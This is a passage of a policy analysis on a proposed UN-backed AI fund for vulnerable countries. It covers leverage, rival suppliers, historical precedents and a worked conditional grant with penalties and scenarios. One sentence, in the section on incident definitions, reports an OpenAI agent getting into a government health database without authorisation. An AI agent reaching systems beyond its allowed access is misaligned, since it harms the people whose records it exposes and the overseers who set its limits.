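Computing thresholds also go out of date quickly. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 256-fold during a four-year grant, so a threshold that covered only the largest systems at the start would cover many ordinary ones by the end. That is a reason to raise the threshold, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's to 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the threshold should fall, because developers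 need less and less computing power to reach a given dangerous ability. No formula fixed in advance can settle which way the threshold should move, so someone will have to review it.

Copying another country's rules is also risky. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. If a grant made before the postponement had required a country to meet those duties from their original date, that country's hospitals would have had to comply 16 months before European ones.

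The joint tests by safety institutes would not be a reliable reference either, because their methods keep changing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test that Singapore, Kenya, the UK and others ran partly to see how well an AI judge agreed with human judges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later test of AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves. In that test, the institutes used two AI judges, recorded more about the quality of the answers and also translated the instructions given to the models. These improvements make scores from different rounds hard to compare. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint test after July 2025, so a grant that relied on a new one each year would have had nothing to use in 2026.

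The grant agreement could require the ministry to test patient chatbots in the main local languages before release and publish the results. An annex would set out the current questions, sample size and pass mark, and a technical committee with equal numbers of members from contributors and recipients would revise it once a year. The UN panel's annual reports could inform the revision, but the panel avoids making policy recommendations, so the committee would have to choose the tests itself.

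Governments will be wary of agreeing to rules that nobody has written yet. Three terms would make this easier to accept. A new annex would take effect only after 12 months' notice, the fund would pay any extra cost, and the committee could change how the ministry tests but not add new duties. If the committee could not agree on a revision, the old annex would stay in force.

Changing the test should not change who passes. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 4% of the questions on the 2027 test and 8% on a harder 2028 version. It may be exactly as safe as before, and the committee can check this by running both versions on an unchanged reference model. If that model's rate rises from 5% to 10%, the new questions are about twice as hard, and the pass mark should rise from 5% to 10%.

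The pass mark could also limit the gap between languages, for instance by allowing the rate of unsafe replies in Swahili to be at most 3 percentage points higher than in English. This gap is less sensitive to harder questions, but a system that was equally dangerous in every language would pass, so the overall limit would still have to apply.

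## Which countries and companies an AI fund could influence

An AI fund's conditions would apply only to governments that take its money, and few powerful AI systems come from the countries it would pay. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimates that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 10%.

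### How AI differs from ozone

The Multilateral Fund paid the countries whose CFC production was a growing risk, rather than the largest polluters. Developed countries used most of the world's CFCs, but they had already promised to cut their use. The remaining danger was growth in countries such as China and India, which were building CFC factories.

The United States and China have accepted no international limits on the AI systems their companies train, and the countries in tier 0 are not close to becoming large developers. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a grant might cover. A run 100 times larger, closer to what the leading developers now use, costs about $1.4 billion before salaries and failed attempts.

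An AI fund could still reduce the harm that badly tested systems cause in poor countries, and the least developed countries alone have more than a billion people. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The fund would do little about that danger. Contributors who mainly want safer frontier models would be paying governments that have little influence over them.

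Poor countries could become a larger risk if developers moved there to escape rules elsewhere, as CFC makers might have done without the ozone treaty's trade ban. A company that put 10,000 chips in a country with no AI law would spend $300 million on them, at $30,000 per chip including servers. That is about nine times what each vulnerable country would receive from an evenly divided $3 billion fund. A government that hoped for taxes and jobs from the site might well give up the grant rather than turn the company away, so the fund would have little influence over the moves that most worried other countries.

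### How far $3 billion goes

If $3 billion were split equally among the UN's 92 vulnerable countries, each would get $32.6 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year over two to four years. The threat of losing the whole grant could outweigh some gain from breaking a condition, and the table estimates how large that gain could be for this group and two smaller ones. As in the earlier examples, the lax fund has a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation and a 0.4 chance of acting on it, and the strict fund has a 0.9 chance of each.

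| Countries sharing $3 billion | Grant for each | Largest gain a lax fund could outweigh | Largest gain a strict fund could outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | $32.6 million | $6.5 million | $26.4 million |
| 46 | $65.2 million | $13.0 million | $52.8 million |
| 30 | $100 million | $20 million | $81 million |

These are the most favourable figures, since they assume that contributors provide the full $3 billion, that none of it goes on administration, and that the fund has not yet paid anything out. The United Nations proposal also suggests a time-limited fund with an exit strategy, so recipients would have no later grant to lose once the fund closed.

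Even the lax fund has enough leverage to get a ministry to adopt a cheap safeguard. Testing a chatbot costs only about $5,400 per language, so a ministry gains little by skipping it unless testing would delay something it badly wants. Neither fund could make a government turn down a large data centre.

The comparison varies widely between Rwanda and Kazakhstan, both on the UN's list of vulnerable countries. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in funding, technology and support for AI in African primary care, starting in Rwanda and aiming to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. The foundation had already promised $7.5 million for a centre in Rwanda that helps AI projects grow. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic signed an agreement with the Rwandan government covering health, education and public services.

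An equal share of the UN fund would be about the size of these offers, so it could matter a great deal to the officials in charge of AI. It would matter less to the finance ministry, because $8 million to $16 million is 0.2% to 0.3% of Rwanda's budget of roughly $5 billion a year.

Kazakhstan's government announced a $2 billion agreement with the chip maker Nvidia in November 2025. That is about 61 times an equal share of the fund, $33 million, so losing a UN grant would hardly influence Kazakhstan's plans for AI. Kazakhstan is well beyond tier 0 and probably would not be among the first recipients, but it is counted in the $33 million average. The average is therefore a poor guide to the fund's leverage over any particular country.

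### Rival suppliers

China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The first signatories in July 2026 included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that more countries signed within weeks, including Togo, Tanzania, Sudan and Dominica.

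曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told them the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. At least seven members are on the UN's list of vulnerable countries: Cuba, Dominica, Kazakhstan, Laos, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo.

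Members pay annual contributions. They can leave on a year's written notice but still owe any unpaid contributions, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026). The organization may well bring training and equipment to its poorer members, but it is not a grant fund like the one Guterres has proposed.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department has offered to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first is a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Tracking could help catch smuggled chips, but it does not require governments to test the AI used in their hospitals.

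The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme run another scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which began moving into implementation in October 2026 with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The bank's environmental and social safeguards apply where it lends, so this money would probably carry some conditions.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest alternative for a fund to compete with. At $2 per chip-hour, a ministry could rent an eight-chip server all year for about $140,000 and run a capable model on it. The licence may forbid some uses, but hardly anyone checks. A fund could still offer reliable electricity, trained staff and data in local languages, which don't come with the download.

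A rival offer weakens a condition only if the country must choose between the offers, or if the rival would replace the money the country loses. Suppose a country expects $32.6 million from the UN fund, and a rival will pay $25 million if that money stops. The country then risks losing only $7.6 million, and a strict fund could outweigh a gain from breaking the condition of at most $6.2 million, down from $26.4 million. If the rival would pay the $25 million either way, the UN fund's leverage does not change.

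So far countries seem able to take both, and Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese organization and Pax Silica. Competition may still make funders more lenient. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), the economist Diego Hernandez found that between 1980 and 2013 the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to loans for African countries that also received Chinese aid. The staff of an AI fund would be under the same pressure if a government could plausibly threaten to go elsewhere.

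### The United States and China at the Security Council

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that worries about safety were no reason to restrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits.

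The day before, in a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had firmly ruled out American support for what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The administration prefers to spread American rules by exporting American products. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an executive order on AI exports that aims for worldwide adoption of US technologies, standards and governance models.

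China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. He criticised exclusive groups that make countries take sides. He supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). He also urged countries to promote open-source models, the approach China favours.

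The US and Chinese positions would both obstruct a conditional fund. The United States objects to an international body that enforces rules. China might support a UN fund, but Fu's principle of free choice would be hard to reconcile with a rule that recipients may buy only certified systems. Both governments also make their own offers to poorer countries, so they have little reason to put UN conditions on their companies' sales.

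Incident reporting is the most likely exception. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to closer cooperation on some technology and security problems (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). A fund that paid poor countries to set up incident offices would fit that position better than one that licensed AI systems.

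The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the United Kingdom would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries with most of the computing power, but the United States would have to change its position first.

### Companies as suppliers

A fund could also influence companies through its purchases, but not enough to change how any leading developer trains its models. If a third of the $3 billion went on chips, cloud computing and software over four years, that would be $250 million a year, divided among many suppliers.

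A developer might change its terms of sale for one product because doing so would cost it little. A fund could require suppliers to give testers access to the ordinary version of a chatbot, report serious incidents to the buyer, and give notice before replacing the model behind it. Developers' chief executives have asked for similar arrangements between governments. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid systems for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

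Vaccines are an encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization has checked vaccines for UN buyers since 1987, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, requires that approval. Manufacturers accepted the checks to reach the market, and the number supplying Gavi grew from five in 2001 to more than fifteen by the early 2020s. But poor countries buy huge quantities of vaccines and are the main customers for some manufacturers, while they are a small market for AI companies. The fund would have more influence over local firms that adapt existing models for clinics and schools, since a $2 million contract could be a large part of such a firm's income.

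### Chips, computing and models as the reward

Several researchers have proposed a larger reward than grants. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguish three things the leading countries could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and part of the profits. Their reasons for sharing include growth in poorer countries and stronger partnerships on governance.

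*Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. A country that wanted the technology would have reason to accept the safety rules in exchange. Unlike Guterres's fund, this plan starts with obligations on the countries where the leading developers are.

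Access to chips can change the behaviour of recipients that want many of them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, under security commitments backed by the American and Emirati governments. Those commitments covered who could obtain the technology rather than whether its uses were safe, but the same incentive might work for safety rules.

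Chip access would give the fund less influence over the poorest countries because they need so few chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most of the world and let companies that met security standards exceed the caps. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count towards the caps. At $30,000 each, 1,700 chips cost $51 million, more than the average vulnerable country would get from the UN fund for all purposes. A tier 0 government could have spent its whole grant on chips without needing a higher cap. The caps mattered to countries that wanted tens of thousands of chips, such as the Gulf states.

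In May 2025, before companies had to comply with that rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. In mid-2026 the administration put an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. Cameron Kerry, one of the Brookings researchers, thought the embargo had damaged American hopes of exporting AI. A country that accepts inspections in return for access will also want to know whether the next American president, or the next dispute between Washington and a company, could end that access.

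The form of access also determines how much leverage the supplier keeps. Suppose a fund has $12 million for computing. If it spends it all on 400 chips delivered in the first year, it has nothing left to withhold. If it pays for $3 million of cloud computing a year for four years, it can still withhold $9 million after the first year and $6 million after the second. A supplier can likewise close an account that gives access to a model, but nobody can take back the model once the recipient has copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

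Guterres suggests that countries in the lowest tiers start with a small amount of local computing and add cloud services, mainly because this costs less at the start. But he also calls for local infrastructure to strengthen national autonomy. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September that every region should have its own computing power and models and be able to examine the systems it uses. A government that shares this view has a reason to refuse cloud access because it can be revoked, which is also what makes it useful for enforcement. A reasonable compromise would be to give a country enough chips of its own to keep hospitals and other public services running, and make only the additional computing time conditional.

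### Certification backed by trade restrictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organization would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI, check each country's laws and regulators, and certify countries rather than companies or models. Member governments could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification could require a country to apply both restrictions, so each new member would further restrict trade with the countries that stayed outside.

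The plan borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and financial crime. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of national income after it is put on the list. For a $15 billion economy, that is about $1.1 billion, or 35 times an equal share of the UN fund. If AI certification had a tenth of that effect, it would matter more to most recipients than the grant.

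But the list also shows how such a system can disadvantage poor countries. The Task Force has about 40 members, and most of the countries on the list have no seat of their own. Poor countries would also probably be the first to fail an AI certification, even if they had hardly any AI to regulate, because they have the fewest trained regulators. The grant and the certificate would therefore work better together. The fund could pay for the regulators a country needs to pass certification, and trade restrictions could start only after the country had received the money and had time to use it. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined its fund and trade ban with later deadlines for developing countries.

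The larger obstacle is that a threat to restrict trade is hard to believe against the United States or China. If either stayed out, members would have to stop importing goods that involve its AI, which could soon include most manufactured goods. Members would lose more than they could plausibly gain. They could instead restrict only AI services above a certain risk level, which would cost them less but put less pressure on the outsider. The scheme probably needs at least one of the two countries to join at the start.

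### Nuclear technology in exchange for inspections

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for trading technology for safety commitments. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the members that have it to cooperate.

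The IAEA funds technical help such as cancer treatment, pest control and training with a little under €100 million a year. Divided among about 150 countries and territories, that is roughly €0.6 million each, which is much less than the AI fund would pay and too little to explain why governments accept inspections. Many never wanted a bomb, or wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. Countries that wanted reactors had a further reason to accept them, because since 1992 the main suppliers have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection.

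The IAEA has also tried withholding help. In 2007, after the Security Council restricted nuclear assistance to Iran, the agency's board cut or suspended 22 of its 55 technical projects there. Iran continued to enrich uranium, which its government valued far more than the projects.

A much larger offer to North Korea also failed. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States and its partners promised two power reactors worth several billion dollars if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The target date was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings only in August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. The freeze had held for eight years, so the reward probably had some effect, but late delivery and cheating both helped end the deal.

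Critics argue that sharing civilian nuclear technology helped weapons spread. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link between weapons programmes and the IAEA's own projects on the nuclear fuel cycle.

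Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to notice and that a country dependent on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions. With AI, too, sharing advanced models could help a recipient misuse them, but a country that relies on foreign computing has a reason to follow its supplier's rules. Cloud access preserves more of the advantages Miller describes than shipping chips does, and far more than releasing a model's weights.

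Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would. They can weigh and seal material, and the IAEA counts about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. AI models have no equivalent amount to measure, and a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 can keep them and decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. India has never signed, and calls the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that inspected a hospital chatbot in Togo but not the largest training runs in the United States and China would face the same complaint. The United States and China would find it harder to answer about AI than about nuclear weapons, because in the treaty they at least promised to negotiate disarmament.

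## A conditional AI fund, worked through with numbers

An AI fund could not make the United States or China accept inspections, but it could ask a government it pays to test the AI used in that country's hospitals. The agreement in this section is illustrative, and no government or UN body has proposed it. Its annual payments, outside verifier and fixed penalty come from the Multilateral Fund's agreement with China. The sums and probabilities are assumptions chosen to show how the rules work together.

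### What the country signs

A tier 0 country of 10 million people signs an agreement for $32 million over four years, about an equal share of a $3 billion fund. It receives $8 million at the start of each year. Of each payment, $2 million covers the staff who record incidents, test systems and keep the computers running, and the fund never cuts this part. The other $6 million, which the country can lose, buys cloud computing, training and data in local languages.

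Before the first payment, the government has to name an office to receive incident reports, list the AI systems in its public hospitals and schools, and give a verifier the legal right to inspect them. These steps could still delay money for the neediest countries, which have the fewest officials to do this work, so the fund gives each applicant $300,000 to hire people for it. The fund does not require a national AI strategy, one of the milestones Guterres suggests, because writing one could hold up the money for a year without making any patient safer.

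After that, three conditions apply, all of which a fund could check today:

1. The government reports every serious AI incident in public services to the fund within 15 days, and its office handles at least 16 of 20 planted reports a year correctly.
2. It tests each AI system in the main local languages before patients or pupils use it, and publishes the results.
3. It accounts for the computing that the grant pays for, using serial numbers and usage records.

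Under the agreement's first condition, an incident is "serious" if an AI system contributed to a death, a hospital admission or unauthorised access to public records. This threshold is lower than the one the United Nations advisory body used in 2024, when it recommended that countries voluntarily share AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". A chatbot that misled 40 patients would fall well short of the UN threshold. Including unauthorised access matters even for a country that buys little AI. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

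The agreement gives the outside laboratory 30 days to object after the ministry publishes a test, to avoid keeping a useful tool out of clinics. If the laboratory does not object, hospitals can start using the system.

The fund proposes three firms as verifier, the country strikes one off, and the fund picks one of the other two. The firm can hold no other contract under the grant, which avoids the conflict of interest that the World Bank had in China. Verification costs $400,000 a year, and the fund pays this on top of the $32 million so that audits do not eat into the country's money. Over four years it adds 5% to the grant. (The agencies' costs added 7% to China's, though they also ran the projects.)

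### What a breach costs

The fund takes each cut from the next payment.

| Breach | Cut |
|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident late | $20,000 for each day after the deadline, up to $600,000 |
| Failing the planted-report check twice in a row | $500,000 |
| Using a system on patients or pupils without a published test | $1 million per system |
| Losing funded chips, or using them off the books | Twice the value of the chips or computing time |
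| Hiding any of these from the verifier | Three times the normal cut, and at least $3 million |

No payment can lose more than $6 million. If the cuts for several breaches add up to more, the country keeps the difference.

The Executive Committee decides on penalties case by case, but in this fund the verifier's finding triggers the cut automatically unless the board votes to waive it. This makes a modest penalty more effective than a drastic threat. Suppose the fund has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and the country is still due $24 million. If governments believe the fund would carry out a threat to cancel everything only one time in ten, the expected loss from a breach is $1.2 million. With an automatic cut of $6 million that the board waives one time in twenty, the expected loss is $2.85 million.

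A government that gains more than $6 million from a breach might still choose to pay the cap. The fund therefore also holds back the $6 million part of every later payment until the breach ends, so a ministry can't pay once and keep using an untested system for the rest of the grant.

The country can appeal to a panel of three. The country and the fund's staff each name one member, and those two choose the third. The panel has 60 days to decide. Meanwhile, the fund keeps the disputed sum in a separate account and pays everything else. China's agreement has no such panel, and the Committee that can cut the money also decides the case.

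### Keeping money at stake after the fourth payment

The fund makes the last payment of the first stage at the start of the fourth year, so without later money it would have nothing to withhold during that year. The agreement therefore promises a second stage of $16 million to countries that have ended any breach. The fund pays it in two parts of $8 million, after four and six years, and $6 million of each part is again at risk.

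| Time since signing | Money at risk without a second stage | Money at risk with one | Largest single cut with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first payment | $18 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| 1 year | $12 million | $24 million | $6 million |
| 2 years | $6 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| 3 years | $0 | $12 million | $6 million |
| 4 years | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
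| 6 years | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second stage doubles the period in which the fund can impose its full penalty, from three years to six. After six years, the fund can again offer only the prospect of a new grant.

The second stage means the fund can support fewer countries. Each agreement takes $54.7 million: $32 million for the first stage, $16 million for the second, $3.2 million for eight years of verification, $0.3 million for preparation and $3.2 million for a reserve to cover missing contributions. A $3 billion fund could therefore support 54 countries, compared with 80 if there were no second stage. If contributors gave only $1 billion, it could support 18. The United Nations proposal for a time-limited fund with an exit strategy would reach more countries but lose its influence over them sooner. For duties that ought to last, such as reporting incidents, funding the smaller group seems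 better, though this would be hard to defend to the 38 vulnerable countries left out.

### Votes, and what contributors owe

The board copies the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, with equal seats for contributors and recipients and decisions that need a majority of each group. If the verifier finds no breach, the fund pays on the agreed date without a board vote. If the verifier's report is late, the fund pays anyway and deducts any penalty from the next payment. These rules prevent contributors from holding up payments and recipients from blocking penalties.

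The published proposals for governing an AI fund are less specific. Computer Weekly reported that the UN's advisory body wanted a new independent structure to manage the fund. A year later Guterres proposed an administrative agent guided by a steering committee, and suggested partnerships with the development banks on governance. The part of his proposal modelled on the Global Fund calls for a "multi-stakeholder" board with "balanced representation", but does not specify which groups would be balanced against each other. If recipients, contributors, UN bodies and companies had equal shares of the seats, recipients would have only a quarter.

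In the example fund, companies that sell AI have no vote, because they would otherwise be voting on the tests for their own products. They might give less money to a fund they cannot help run. That matters for Guterres's plan, because he hopes technology platforms will donate.

Recipients care about who writes the rules. In September 2026 the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund for AI capacity (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). The same week her foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Equal votes partly address this objection. The agreement also bars the board from adding duties to a grant after a country has signed it.

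A more cautious design separates funding from safety requirements. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a single UN "roadmap" with six annexes, which governments would settle over 24 months. One annex covers access to computing, through a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Separate annexes cover the testing of advanced models and minimum standards for the AI that governments use. Countries could take the computing without accepting the tests, so few would object to joining, but the funding would give them no reason to test.

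The two designs could still work together. Camelli and de Mooij's public-sector standards would cover procurement, audits and human oversight. If governments negotiated them at the UN, an AI fund could adopt them as its conditions, which would make it harder to claim that the contributors had written the rules.

Contributors have duties too. The fund signs an agreement only when it holds the money or a legally binding pledge for the full amount. This is modelled on the vaccine bonds that the United Nations proposal describes. Governments make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against them, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gets the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres suggests similar bonds for data centres. They would also make the fund's promises more believable, because the recipient's money would already be in the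 bank and a contributor that stopped paying would default on investors. The interest would use up some of the contributions.

A contributor that falls more than a year behind loses its vote until it pays. That is a weak penalty for a government that wants to leave, so the reserve does more to protect recipients. Money that a recipient forfeits goes to other recipients and never reduces a contributor's bill, so contributors have no financial reason to look for breaches. The fund publishes each country's cuts and late contributions. Guterres also wants contributions and decisions to be public, but the financial reports in the UN proposal would show only the fund's overall spending.

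If contributors fail to pay in full, the country's largest possible cut falls by $2 for every $1 missing from a payment. If more than a quarter of a payment is still missing after six months, all conditions except the duty to report serious incidents lapse until the money arrives. China's agreement has a limited version of this rule. China agreed not to seek more money for the consumption it had agreed to reduce, but only on the understanding that the Committee met its own funding obligations.

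### Four cases

**The country complies.** It brings three new AI systems a year into its hospitals and schools and tests each one in four languages, before use and every year afterwards. That makes 30 rounds of testing in four years, or 120 tests. At $5,400 each, they cost $648,000, about 2% of the grant. The protected part of the money covers this. The incident office handles 90% of its reports properly, so its chance of failing the planted-report check twice in a row at any point in the four years is less than 1%. The country receives all $32 million on the agreed dates.

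Costs this low should deter few applicants, but some governments would refuse the conditions on principle. Nigeria's vice-president told the General Assembly in September that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Jahangir and Hendrix report that India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI. The fund could sign other countries instead, since it can't afford all 92 anyway, but patients in the countries that refused would get neither the money nor the tests.

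**The country reports an incident late.** In the second year, a hospital chatbot tells patients with chest pain to stay at home, and three of them end up in intensive care. The ministry argues internally about whose fault it was and reports the incident on day 36, which is 21 days late. The fund deducts $20,000 for each late day, or $420,000 in total, which reduces the next payment to $7.58 million.

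The ministry could have hidden the incident. The cut for a late report stops growing after 30 days, at $600,000, whereas a hidden incident would cost the ministry at least $3 million if it came out. Allowing for the one in twenty chance of a waiver, hiding the incident costs less on average than reporting it late only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.21. If the minister would also give $500,000 to avoid the embarrassment of the incident becoming known, that threshold rises to about 0.33. A steeper penalty for late reports would give a ministry that had already missed the deadline less reason to report.

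**Outsiders find a concealed breach.** In the third year a nurse tells a newspaper that two hospitals have been using untested diagnostic systems. The ministry had told the verifier that neither system was in use. A newspaper story isn't proof, so the verifier has 30 days to open a special inspection, and it finds both systems in the hospitals' records. The normal cut would be $2 million. Concealment triples it to $6 million, which is also the cap. The country receives only the protected $2 million of its fourth payment, which brings its total to $26 million.

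Suppose the country appeals, and the panel finds that the ministry had published a test of one of the systems under an earlier product name. The cut falls to $3 million, the fund pays the other $3 million with interest, and the total rises to $29 million.

Whether the rules would have deterred the ministry depends on its chance of being caught. If it gained $3 million by skipping the tests and the verifier had a 0.4 chance of catching it, the expected loss was 0.4 × 0.95 × $6 million, or $2.28 million, less than it gained. If nurses, journalists and researchers had a separate 0.3 chance of exposing the breach, the combined chance of detection was 0.58 and the expected loss was $3.3 million, more than it gained. A confidential phone line for hospital staff could therefore be enough to deter cheating, and it costs far less than doubling the number of inspections. The fund would also have to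 accept evidence about earlier years. Even then, it could not withhold anything for a breach that came to light after the last payment, a problem the Multilateral Fund had with its finished CFC agreements.

The harder objection is that a cut harms the public for its government's breach. The forfeited $6 million is 60 cents a person, and people mainly lose computing time and training. The incident office and the testers keep their funding, and a UN agency can pay their staff directly if the ministry can't be trusted with the money. Sending the forfeited money to the country's universities would harm the public less, but a government that expected this would have less reason to fear a cut. Having a penalty means accepting some harm to the public, which is a good reason for the cap.

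**A contributor defaults.** A government that owes 30% of the fund's money stops paying after the second tranche, leaving each remaining payment $2.4 million short. The reserve covers all of the third payment's shortfall but only $0.8 million of the fourth's, so the fourth payment is $6.4 million. The country receives $30.4 million in total. Because this is $1.6 million less than planned, its largest possible cut falls from $6 million to $2.8 million.

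Without a reserve, the third and fourth payments would each be $5.6 million, more than a quarter short, so the country would be free of the conditions on testing and computing six months after the third payment. The same happens in the second stage, because the reserve is empty by then. A vote in one contributor's parliament would end most of the fund's influence from the fifth year. Patients might still be protected, because the testers' wages are paid first from whatever money arrives and the ministry would save little by dismissing them.

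| Case | What the country loses | What it receives over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Nothing | $32 million |
| Incident report 21 days late | $420,000 | $31.58 million |
| Two untested systems, concealed | $6 million | $26 million |
| Contributor default, with the reserve | $1.6 million | $30.4 million |
| Contributor default, without the reserve | $4.8 million | $27.2 million |

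### Narrower and wider conditions

The agreement in this example covers funded computing and the government's own hospitals and schools. A fund could ask for less by attaching conditions only to what it buys, or for more by seeking changes in national policy. A treaty that also offered access to technology would go further.

| | Conditions on funded assets only | Conditions on national policy | Treaty with technology access |
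|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Enough, because cheating gains little | Enough to get a law passed, too little to turn away a large investor | Strongest, if suppliers act together |
| Additionality | Good for the equipment, but risky work can move to other machines | Doubtful, because many governments would have passed the law anyway | Good where access persuades a country to join |
| Speed | Months | A year or more for a new law | Many years |
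| Consent | Easiest | Hardest | Strong if recipients help write the treaty, weaker if staying out costs them trade |

Suppose the conditions cover only the assets the fund pays for. A grant buys a centre with 330 chips, and the operator secretly rents out a quarter of their time. At $2 per chip-hour, this earns about $1.4 million a year. The penalty is twice that, and the electricity meter makes detection likely, say with a probability of 0.9, so the expected loss is about $2.5 million, more than the operator gains. But if hospitals use 20 AI systems and the fund bought five, the conditions don't cover the other 15. A ministry could also run its riskiest system on a server the fund didn't buy. This is still a reasonable place to start for a new fund with little trust and no treaty, and the conditions could extend to the hospitals at the first renewal.

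Conditions on national policy would cover all 20 systems and private clinics too, but this coverage would be mostly nominal. The threat of a $6 million cut would not make a government keep to a strict licensing law that would drive away a large data centre. Such conditions also provoke the strongest objections about sovereignty. Of the three versions, this one requires the most consent and probably improves safety the least.

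A treaty adds a loss that doesn't shrink as the fund pays out. Suppose that losing access to advanced chips and models would cost the country $40 million. With a 0.58 chance of detection and suppliers that cut off access as reliably as the fund cuts its payments, the expected loss from a breach rises from $3.3 million to about $25 million. If suppliers act on only one detected breach in five, it rises to about $8 million. Most of the treaty's advantage depends on whether the supplying governments would act against a friendly country, and their record with aid conditions is not encouraging.

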